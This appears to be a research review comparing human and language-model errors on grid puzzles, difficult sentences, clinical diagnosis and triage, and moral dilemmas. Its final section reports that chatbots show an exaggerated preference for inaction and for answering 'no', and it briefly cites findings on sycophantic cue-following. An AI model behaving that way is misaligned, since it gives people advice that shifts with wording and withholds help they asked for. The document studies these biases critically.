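With a theory of fallacies, researchers can find only the errors it predicts. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, started instead from wrong answers and looked for rules that could have produced them.

The study used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most common wrong answer matches the rule that the rightmost shape turns red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

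LeGris and colleagues use a method they call behaviour-conditioned symbolic synthesis to find such rules automatically. They start with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. They give Google's Gemini this program, the puzzle and one wrong answer, and ask it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. In this case, an edited program selects the rightmost shape instead of the least common one. Ordinary software then runs the edited program on the new grid, and the researchers keep it only if the output matches the wrong answer. Gemini makes 15 attempts for each wrong answer and may change up to two, four or eight lines.

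A language model asked to explain an error can easily make up a plausible explanation, so running the program is an important safeguard because it checks that the explanation reproduces the error. On grids of ten or more cells, the researchers allowed up to two cells to differ, since people sometimes click on the wrong one. They also excluded blank answers, copies of the examples and answers that were almost correct.

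The human answers came from an earlier collection with more than 1,700 participants. The method reproduced 49.1% of 7,402 wrong attempts. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, it reproduced about 52%, while a search through more than 16 million single-line changes reproduced 26%. Many errors therefore match programs that differ from the correct one in several places but share much of its structure.

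A person may not have followed the rule in a program that reproduces their error. For the errors it could reproduce, the method found a median of two different programs each, and LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model how someone arrived at a rule. They did not try the method on arbitrary wrong grids that nobody had produced. If it could reproduce many of those too, its success with real errors would be less informative.

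### Simpler rules, partial rules and wrong attributes

LeGris and colleagues then ran the same analysis on two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, with GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort. The most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so weaker ones provide more errors to study. These are the results for the puzzles with hand-written solutions:

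| | Accuracy | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening (percentage points) | Rule fits some but not all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 | 33.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 | 33.0% |
| *People* | 59.9% | 52.4% | 13.9 | 22.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.1 | 19.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 | 14.7% |

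"Extra shortening" measures whether wrong answers come from simpler rules. The programs for people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct programs on average. But the editing method can only replace lines or make them redundant, so it tends to shorten programs anyway. As a control, LeGris and colleagues had Gemini edit the same programs to produce the correct answers. Those programs were 5.2% shorter, so the extra shortening beyond the effect of editing was 13.9 percentage points.

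In one puzzle, the solver must find which of a framed pattern's eight rotations and reflections fits the surrounding cells. Two common wrong answers correspond to programs that always apply the same reflection or rotation. These programs are simpler because they don't need to search for the one that fits, which makes 14 lines of the correct program redundant.

The control could be stricter. The original program already gives the correct answer, so Gemini did not have to change much. Any edit that makes a program wrong might disconnect some of its lines, whether or not people prefer simple rules. Programs altered at random to give wrong answers would be a better comparison. The researchers created such errors to check their method but did not use them as a control for length.

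The results for GPT-OSS-120B are less open to this objection because they compare errors with other errors. The less effort the model used, the shorter the programs that reproduced its mistakes. LeGris and colleagues infer that limited resources lead people and models to adopt simpler rules. The human result does not fully fit this inference, because people were less accurate than Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, but the programs for their errors were shortened slightly less. Different versions of Gemini edited the human and model programs for these puzzles, so this small difference may mean little.

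Partial rules are another sign of an incomplete search. LeGris and colleagues ran each program on the puzzle's examples and found that 20.9% of the human errors they could reproduce corresponded to rules that fitted some examples but not others. They liken this to satisficing, or settling for a rule that is good enough. Another 1.7% corresponded to rules that fitted every example but gave a different result on the new grid, so these answers were arguably as reasonable as the official one.

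The programs for the remaining 77.4% fitted none of the examples, which is some evidence against the idea that people accept a rule once it explains enough examples. Some people may have had roughly the right rule but never checked it carefully, or the program may not have captured the rule they used.

When people's rules fitted only some examples, those rules were more likely to fit the first examples (35.8%) than the last ones (16.4%). People may test a rule on the examples in order and stop too soon. Puzzle designers may also put simpler examples first, so a rule that ignores a later complication would still fit the early ones. Shuffling the examples would help decide between these explanations.

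The most common error was choosing the wrong attribute, as when someone selects a shape by its position instead of its rarity. Gemini also sorted the programs into categories, and it put 45.2% of people's errors in this one. This category accounted for 42.6% of GPT-OSS-120B's errors at low effort and 63.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's on 56 puzzles that people and all the model configurations sometimes got wrong. In a test on 148 artificial errors, the complete procedure recovered the intended category up to 76% of the time, so small differences between categories are unreliable.

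### Different puzzles and different mistakes

Despite the broad similarities, people and models differ in which puzzles they fail. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and those of each model configuration was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. The correlation with people was still positive, whereas *Humanity's First Exam* found a reversed order of difficulty, but it had deliberately selected prompts that models failed.

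The models agree with each other partly because three of the four configurations are the same model at different levels of effort. People saw the puzzles as coloured grids, while the models read them as rows of numbers, so a shape could be obvious to a person but hard for a model to notice. The puzzles have also been public for years, so the models may have seen solutions to some of them during training. The low correlation shows that how hard these puzzles are for people is a poor guide to which ones a model will fail, but it does not by itself show that people and models search for rules differently.

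LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the functions that each edited program had gained or lost. Given one error of each kind on the same puzzle, a classifier would pick out the model's error 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Model errors more often involved added arithmetic, such as doubling a number (10% to 16%, against about 5% for people). People more often left out a single drawing or recolouring step (about 12%, against 2% to 9% for models).

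The classifiers did better with GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, scoring 68% to 77%. For the two configurations that were more accurate than people, the classifiers scored 57% to 63%, which was not reliably better than guessing. This could mean that better models make more human-like mistakes, or the classifiers may have had too few errors to learn from. These two configurations left only 197 and 236 errors for training, compared with 714 and 991 for the other two.

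### Sentences that are easy to misread

Whether better models make more human-like errors depends heavily on the measure. Richardson and colleagues found a weak trend toward more human-like errors in better models, but on the everyday causal questions, the most accurate models matched people less closely. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) found both patterns in the same experiment.

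Researchers tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. Four of the kinds were garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an interpretation that later words rule out. One example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Readers first think the man hunted the deer, then discover that "the deer" is the subject of "ran". The other kinds contained nested clauses, several negatives or two easily confused nouns. Each difficult sentence had an easier counterpart, and a short question tested comprehension.

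People answered 28.3% of the questions about difficult sentences correctly. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort scored only 46.8% on garden-path sentences but 93.7% on the other kinds. With more reasoning, its average over all seven kinds of sentence rose from 65.6% to about 89%. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that models do well on nested clauses because they can hold more in memory than people, whereas a garden-path sentence requires the reader to abandon an interpretation. They did not test this explanation.

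The first measure of similarity was whether a model, like people, did worse on the difficult sentences than on the easier ones. Models of medium strength usually did, while weak models did badly on both and strong models did well on both. One type of sentence had two easily confused nouns, such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain". Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 models were too weak to show the human pattern on these sentences, the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) showed it, and the largest were too accurate to show it.

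This result is partly built into the measure, because a model that gets nearly everything right cannot show a large gap. Amouyal and colleagues also ranked the seven kinds of sentence by difficulty for models and for people, then compared the rankings. Larger models' rankings were generally closer to people's. The rank correlation reached 0.93 for OpenAI's o4-mini, although a correlation over seven items is imprecise. A model can therefore make few errors and still have a difficulty ranking similar to people's.

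The human scores also reflect the conditions of the test. Participants saw one word every half second, could not reread the sentence, and had five seconds to answer. A missing answer counted as wrong. The models had the whole sentence available throughout.

Some questions would probably have caused trouble even without these restrictions. When people are asked whether the man hunted the deer, the expected answer is no, because the sentence doesn't specify what he hunted. People gave that answer 13.3% of the time for sentences of this type, and only 19.1% of the time for easier versions such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted." The structure of the easier versions isn't misleading, so most people were probably making a sensible guess about what the man was hunting.

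## Medical diagnosis and treatment decisions

Unlike the logic problems and grid puzzles, which gave the solver every necessary fact, diagnosis usually starts with only a few. The doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people a year in the United States. Psychologists and doctors have studied these errors for decades, so models' errors can be compared with named human ones.

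### One patient and three errors

Suppose Ruth, who is 66, has had back pain since a weekend of gardening. The cause is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that has weakened one of her vertebrae, but her doctor first suspects a strained muscle. When Ruth says she has been exhausted for months and that the pain wakes her at night, the doctor blames the exhaustion on poor sleep. This is anchoring, or holding on to a first impression despite evidence against it.

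If the doctor then sends Ruth home with painkillers and checks nothing else, the error is premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis before verifying it properly. The doctor might instead order an X-ray, see a collapsed vertebra and stop there because a fracture explains the pain. This error is called search satisficing, which means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation. A blood test could have revealed why the vertebra collapsed.

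A model could make the same mistakes with Ruth's written notes. It might suggest a muscle strain early in its reasoning trace and fit the exhaustion into that explanation. It might give a final answer without asking for any tests, or it might ask for the X-ray, report the fracture and recommend treating it.

The causes would probably differ. The doctor may be tired, or may have seen three strained backs that morning. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which those with burnout or fatigue were more likely to report a major error. A model doesn't get tired, but reordering the same clinical information can change its accuracy, so it might matter whether Ruth's notes begin with the gardening or the exhaustion.

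The three labels also overlap. A doctor anchored on a muscle strain has little reason to keep looking, so a single missed diagnosis may fit all three.

### Biases known from studies of doctors

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro on ten well-documented biases. They wrote two versions of a short clinical case for each bias and had the models answer as 500 invented clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location. GPT-4 was biased on nine of the ten, as Petrova (2025) recounts in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. These are four of its results:

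| Difference between the versions | GPT-4's answer | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of lung cancer surgery given as survival or as mortality | Recommends surgery | 75% | 12% |
| Case opens with coughing up blood or with chronic lung disease | Lists a blood clot in the lung as a possibility | 100% | 26% |
| Patient later dies or recovers | Rates the same treatment inappropriate | 85% | 0% |
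| Disease is common or rare | Interprets a positive screening test correctly | 94% | 93% |

The last row is the exception because GPT-4 took into account how common a disease is when interpreting a test. Doctors often ignore this, much as Tversky and Kahneman's participants ignored the proportions of engineers and lawyers.

Wang and Redelmeier conclude that the models' biases were generally larger than those of practising clinicians. They took the clinicians' results from earlier research rather than testing doctors on the same cases. For the lung cancer surgery, Petrova reports a difference of 34 percentage points among physicians who had answered a similar question, compared with 63 points for GPT-4.

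A gap in percentage points can also make a uniform group look more biased than a varied one. Suppose survival figures make surgery slightly more attractive to everyone. Among doctors with a range of opinions, only those who were nearly undecided will change their answer. GPT-4 answered for all 500 invented clinicians, and their characteristics made little difference to the results. If GPT-4 only slightly favors one treatment, the same small effect could change most of its 500 answers. Its 63-point gap may therefore be partly due to this uniformity rather than to a stronger reaction to the wording.

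Gemini showed no such effect for surgery. In one case, pressure to order a test made it less likely to order one. Its biases therefore differed from both GPT-4's and doctors'. Both models are old, and their results are a poor guide to how current models behave.

Even GPT-4's susceptibility to bias depends on the kind of question. UC Santa Cruz's *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* tested six models on 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, altered to invite common biases, and found that GPT-4 stood out for its resilience. Wording may matter more in a choice about surgery, which depends partly on how someone weighs the risks, than in an exam question with one correct answer.

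Models were also more uniform than doctors in a study of treatment priorities. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a survey that 137 primary-care physicians had answered in 2017. The survey described two patients who smoked and had obesity and high blood pressure, and asked which preventive services the doctor would discuss in a long visit and in a short one with five minutes to spare. The models answered as 137 invented physicians and followed the guidelines of 2017.

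The models ranked the services much as the doctors had, with an average rank correlation of 0.83, but their ratings varied far less from one invented physician to the next. When doctors were split over a service, the models usually left it out. These services included advice on diet, exercise and weight. In the short visits, 38% of doctors gave this advice high priority, compared with only 8.8% of the models' invented physicians. The original survey had found that doctors neglected such advice despite its large expected benefit, so the models exaggerated a human error.

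Several models did better than the doctors by another measure. The services they chose would add more years of life per service, partly because they chose fewer services. This measure favours a short list of the most valuable services, even if the patient would benefit from others.

### Changing the evidence to change the diagnosis

In most of these pairs, the right answer stays the same and a biased solver changes its answer. Testing for anchoring requires pairs in which new evidence changes the right answer, but an anchored solver keeps its original one. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 such pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The benchmark is named after the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar solution when a problem needs a different one.

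Each pair begins with a control case, written as a patient's own account. Chen and colleagues identified the findings that separated the correct diagnosis from its closest rival, then had a language model replace them with findings that pointed to the rival. The rest of the account stayed the same. Their main measure is

bias trap rate = pairs where the model gives the original diagnosis both times / pairs where it gets the control case right

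Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 control cases right. On the altered versions of those 80, it repeats the original diagnosis 20 times and gives another wrong diagnosis 10 times. Its bias trap rate is 20/80, or 25%. It gets both cases right in 50 of the 100 pairs.

Chen and colleagues report that leading models were highly accurate on the control cases but also had high bias trap rates. GPT-5 completely ignored the decisive findings in more than 35% of its errors. Where it did mention them, it analyzed them too little in 43% of the errors and in 22% explained them away, as Ruth's doctor did with her exhaustion.

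Some of these errors may come from a lack of knowledge rather than faulty reasoning. The control case tests only whether a model can recognise the original disease. A model that had never learned the rival disease's symptoms could answer it correctly and would probably still repeat the original diagnosis. Giving each model a typical case of the rival disease would help to show whether it lacks this knowledge.

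Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid. They were checking the questions, so their ratings do not measure how often doctors make the same errors.

### Models that have to ask for information

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to request evidence, whereas MedEinst provides it all at once. A haematologist wrote 20 difficult blood cancer cases, and 32 models worked through each in three rounds, first an outpatient visit, then hospital tests, and finally detailed genetic results. At each turn, the model could either request one item, such as a blood count or biopsy, or submit a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

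Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall (68.1%) and Llama 3.3 70B lowest (40.2%). The models obtained about 57% of the available items in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where they made an average of 1.8 requests. As a result, they often chose a treatment without seeing genetic results that should have affected the choice.

Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. But a more capable model may both ask better questions and interpret the answers better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B made nearly the same number of requests (4.3 and 4.1 per round), but Sonnet scored 25 points higher. Also testing every model with the complete file would show how much accuracy they lost by not asking.

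Claude Opus 4.6 also searched the reasoning traces for errors, using a list of error types adapted from research on doctors. Only 17 of the models provided full traces, which gave 1,008 evaluations, each covering one model's work on one round of one case. Opus 4.6 found 93 errors in 89 of these evaluations, most often search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring.

The traces contain clear examples of each:

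- **Anchoring:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, for a man with a lump on his ankle. It then assumed from two of his medicines that he had HIV, and kept to that diagnosis for the rest of the round. The medicines were to prevent infection after a transplant, and his lymphoma had returned.
- **Premature closure:** Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting a single test. A blood count would have pointed to acute leukaemia.
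- **Stopping the search:** GPT-OSS-20B wrote that it needed a genetic test to tell whether a lymphoma required stronger treatment. It did not request the test, assumed the result would be negative and chose the standard treatment. Opus 4.6 labelled this premature closure too, although it also resembles search satisficing.

The third example resembles the SaliTrap answers in which a model noticed an impossible premise and carried on anyway.

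The share of evaluations with an error ranged from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. Each model had about 60 evaluations, so these rates represent one error and 16 errors. The gap between the extremes is too large to be chance, but a difference between one error and three would mean little. An Anthropic model labelled the evaluations, and two of the three models with the lowest rates were also Anthropic's. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 evaluations, but labels from another company's model would be a useful comparison.

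The overall rate of 8.8% covers only faults visible in the reasoning. Braitsch and colleagues left wrong diagnoses, missed findings and incomplete testing out of the taxonomy because they measured these separately. In the third round, only 41.6% of diagnoses were fully correct.

They also looked for anchoring by tracking how diagnoses changed between rounds. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly correct, 65.6% of the time it did not reach a fully correct one by the third round. This is weak evidence of anchoring because the standard for a fully correct diagnosis became stricter over the rounds. Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified a relapsed leukaemia and its key mutation, but received only partial credit because it left out the formal subtype and two complications. The share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% in the first round to 11.6% in the third.

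No doctors took the test, so it is unknown whether they would have asked for more, or done better, on these 20 cases. The comparison with inexperienced clinicians comes from earlier descriptions of their errors.

Models also did poorly at listing alternative diagnoses, scoring 43.6% on average compared with 66.6% for the main diagnosis. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a similar gap in a study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, which gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages. The models' final diagnoses were correct more than 90% of the time, but every model failed to produce an adequate list of alternatives in more than 80% of attempts. Doctors need that list early to decide which tests to order.

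### Triage as the evidence arrives

Emergency departments judge urgency before they know the diagnosis. A triage nurse asks what is wrong, takes measurements and a short history, and assigns a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether six models improved as this conversation went on. They used 425 conversations generated by language models from real hospital records and 50 written by emergency clinicians.

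Each model assigned a level after the first four utterances, which contain the main complaint, and again after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining conversation. The researchers scored it with a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Mistaking level 1 for level 5 therefore counts 16 times as much as mistaking it for level 2. These are the results for the 425 generated conversations and the records behind them:

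| | Complete hospital record | After the opening exchange | After the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

No model improved reliably when given more of the conversation, and the two Qwen models became clearly worse. Letting the models reason before answering did not remove the problem. All six did much better with a written record than with a full conversation based on it, so a test that uses only completed records would overestimate their ability.

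Srirag and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to anchoring on the main complaint. Their evidence comes from deleting or moving parts of the conversation. Without the opening exchange, agreement at the first checkpoint fell by 0.03 to 0.21, while deleting later parts made almost no difference.

Their other results fit anchoring less well. When they moved the opening exchange, which contains the complaint, to the end, the models' final scores stayed within about 0.03 of the originals. The scores should have changed more if the models had anchored on whatever came first. The models seem to rely on the content of the complaint, wherever it appears. The scores are not conclusive, however, because changes in individual answers could have cancelled out.

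Later parts of the conversation also affected the models, but moved them away from the correct answer. The researchers measured the probability that each of the four open-weight models gave to the correct level. Between the first and last checkpoints, this probability typically fell by half in one model and by five sixths in another, whereas anchoring would have left it unchanged. On the clinician-written conversations the changes were less consistent, and one model moved towards the correct answer.

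Three clinicians also triaged 50 of the generated conversations. At each checkpoint, they and the models could either assign a triage level or wait for more of the conversation. The clinicians usually waited longer than the models, and their agreement with the correct levels ranged from 0.887 to 0.943, while the best model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 0.295. The clinicians had only three months to two years of experience in emergency work.

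Such high agreement is surprising, because Srirag and colleagues also cite research showing that real triage nurses make mistakes. The generated conversations may contain clearer clues to the correct level than real ones do. If so, the clinicians would score lower in a real emergency department, but the models still missed clues that people with little experience noticed. The models scored higher on the 50 conversations that clinicians had written, between 0.48 and 0.63 at the end, but the three clinicians did not triage those.

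### Whether doctor and model miss the same patients

Amoei and colleagues argue that having a doctor and a model check each other can be useful even if both anchor, because their errors can affect different patients. For example, a doctor might miss the cancer causing a patient's back pain after a morning of seeing strained backs, but catch it on another day. A model might miss it whenever the notes emphasise gardening. Safety depends on how often both miss the same case.

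Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose the same 100 patients, and each misses 10. This table compares an overlap of one patient with an overlap of eight:

| | 1 shared miss | 8 shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 88 |
| Only the doctor wrong | 9 | 2 |
| Only the model wrong | 9 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 8 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.78 |

The first column shows the overlap expected if the errors are independent. Suppose a second doctor reviews every patient on whom only one of the two, the first doctor or the model, is wrong, and always finds the right diagnosis. In the first column, the second doctor reviews 18 patients, and missed diagnoses fall from 10 to 1. In the second column, the second doctor reviews only 4 patients, and 8 diagnoses are still missed. Some of those 8 might be caught anyway if the first doctor and the model gave different wrong diagnoses.

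The benefit also depends on what happens after a disagreement. If the doctor always accepted the model's answer, the doctor would miss 10 diagnoses in either column. In the first column, that would correct nine of the doctor's errors and introduce nine new ones.

Amoei and colleagues therefore propose that each hospital compare its own clinicians with a model before adopting it. Clinicians would record their diagnoses without seeing the model's, the model would work from the same information, and reviewers would sort the cases into the four groups in the table. In their example, an audit of 1,000 cases finds 80 errors by the clinician alone, 60 by the model alone and 15 by both. The total error rates are therefore 9.5% for clinicians and 7.5% for the model. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, roughly half the 15 found.

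One proposal is to reject a model if the errors it shares with clinicians exceed, for example, 1.2 times the number expected if their errors were independent. That rule seems too strict. In the proposal's own example, it would reject a model that was right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians got wrong. It also requires very large samples. By the proposal's calculations, a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000. It would be more useful to base the decision on the number of shared errors and how much harm they cause.

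In a comparison on 2,133 written cases, cited by Amoei and colleagues, models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from each other's. In Srirag and colleagues' study, the models also agreed with each other more than with the correct triage levels. A doctor may therefore be a better check on a model than a second model. But in breast screening, tumours that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

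Errors that are independent at first can become shared once doctor and model see each other's answers. Across 58 cases examined in one trial, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. Doctors can also adopt a model's errors, so Amoei and colleagues want them to record their own judgement before seeing its answer.

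### From written cases to clinics

Models can outperform doctors when someone else has already gathered the facts. NEJM Journal Watch reports that Google's medical system AMIE listed the correct diagnosis more often than unassisted physicians did across more than 300 published cases. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) also reported that a model surpassed physicians. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) compared models with physicians on a general practitioner's work and found that the models were generally better at tasks that depend on knowledge but worse at reasoning and interaction.

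A written case leaves out much of this interaction. Its author has already chosen which facts to mention, and the case has a definite answer. Published cases are also often unusual, so a model's score on them can't be used to estimate how many ordinary patients it would misdiagnose. Simulated patients solve only part of the problem. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, they insisted on their own wrong diagnoses, using phrases such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". The researchers acknowledge that real patients are usually less technical and less insistent, so the test may overstate how often patients mislead a model.

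Researchers also score diagnoses of written cases as final, but many diagnoses in a clinic are provisional. Ruth's doctor could ask her to return in two weeks if the pain has not gone, and order the blood test then. The first diagnosis would still be wrong, but the delay might do her little harm, whereas it could be fatal for a patient with a heart attack.

A model's score also does not measure how much it would help a doctor. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on six complex cases each, some with only standard reference tools and others with GPT-4 as well. Access to GPT-4 did not improve their diagnoses, although GPT-4 did better on its own. Amoei and colleagues cite a review of such studies in which doctors and models working together did not reliably outperform the better of the two working alone.

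Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published the four-way count for its own patients, comparing unaided clinicians with a fixed version of the model. A study of actual care would also have to follow patients long enough to learn the right diagnosis and whether a delay harmed them. If serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, a study of 1,000 patients would include only about ten such cases, too few to estimate precisely how many a model prevents.

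## Advice on moral dilemmas

Moral advice is harder to check than a diagnosis, because people disagree about moral dilemmas even when they know all the facts. Researchers therefore test whether the advice changes when only the presentation of the dilemma changes. GPT-4's recommendation on lung cancer surgery similarly depended on whether it was given survival or mortality figures.

### Omission bias

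Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by an action as worse than equal harm caused by inaction. In a study of 313 people, *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) replicated a classic 1991 demonstration of this bias.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, test models for it with pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's say-so, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects, and the question is whether to stop the friend. There are four possible pairs of answers:

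| Have the friend do it? | Stop the friend? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly both times | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Goes on suffering both times | Consistent |
| No | No | Suffers in the first version, dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first version, suffers in the second | Action bias |

Omission bias is easily confused with status quo bias, which *CogBias* (2026) defines as a preference for the current state over the alternatives. The two biases usually favour the same choice, but they differ in the second version of the deer problem, where the driver must act to keep the deer alive.

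### Models compared with people

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave dilemmas to people and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The first of their four studies used 22 dilemmas and had 285 participants, chosen to represent the US population. In thirteen of the dilemmas, the benefits of a choice conflicted with a moral rule, as in a decision about medically assisted suicide. In the other nine, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, as in a decision about whether to save water in a drought.

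On the 13 moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that this happened whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Strict rule-following therefore can't explain the difference, since it gives no reason to avoid actions that break no rule.

On the other nine dilemmas, the models were more altruistic than people, but only when altruism meant doing nothing. For example, someone who hates a job that helps many people can be altruistic by not quitting. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not.

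Cheung and colleagues preregistered two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, and found the models' omission bias again in both. The second used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. According to Dolan, people did not share the models' strong omission bias on these problems. The word "amplified" therefore better describes the results on the more serious dilemmas, where people had the same bias to a lesser degree.

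### Answering no to both questions

The two preregistered studies found a separate bias towards answering "no" in most of the models. 404 Media illustrates it with someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model tends to say no both when asked "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and when asked whether it would stay in the meeting rather than help.

Separating this from omission bias takes questions in which "no" sometimes means acting. The roommate problem can be extended to four:

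| Starting point | Question | Omission bias favours | A bias towards "no" favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | Yes | No |
| With the roommate, before the call | Do you leave to join the call? | No | No |
| With the roommate, before the call | Do you stay and help? | Yes | No |

On the Reddit problems, the average size of this bias was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, according to 404 Media. A model with a bias of 33.7 points might recommend leaving the call 33% of the time when asked "Do you leave?" and 67% of the time when asked "Do you stay?" People who ask for advice usually pick one wording without thinking about it, and with such a model the wording could determine the advice they get.

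People tend to agree when answering yes-no questions, a well-known bias called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were instead biased towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with yes and no increased the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The difference between the human and model biases makes it unlikely that models simply copied theirs from the way people answer surveys.

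Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

### Post-training as a source of the biases

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, which had only learned to predict text; a version post-trained as a chatbot; and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Maier told Dolan that these biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour.

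Centaur is a useful control because it shows that further training doesn't always produce these biases. The base model is a weaker control because a model that answered at random would show neither bias. The base model's result is therefore informative only if its answers depended on the dilemma. The comparison also covers only one model family and does not identify which part of the chatbot training was responsible. Raters may have rewarded cautious answers, for instance, but testing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without such ratings.

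Prompt format can also distort such comparisons. A chatbot is trained for conversation and may behave oddly when researchers give it plain text to match the base model. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) found such distortions in chat models from the research institute Ai2, but not in Meta's chat model built on the same base model. This is a little reassuring about Cheung and colleagues' result, since Meta also makes Llama 3.1.

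Research on other biases also points to post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined biases such as adopting an answer that the prompt suggests. In four of five model families, the base model followed these cues only 0.2% to 4% as often as the post-trained model. The base models did contain a faint internal trace of the biases, which post-training made three to five times stronger.

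Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give pretraining a larger role. The two views are compatible if pretraining gives a model weak tendencies and post-training determines which of them affect its answers. Cheung and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that post-training contributes to the bias towards "no", but not that it is the only cause.

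### Newer models and the bias towards "no"

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, retested the yes-no bias on ten newer models, mostly with Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas. The main questions asked whether the model approved of a course of action or opposed it. The bias is

b = P(endorses the action when that takes a "yes") − P(endorses it when that takes a "no")

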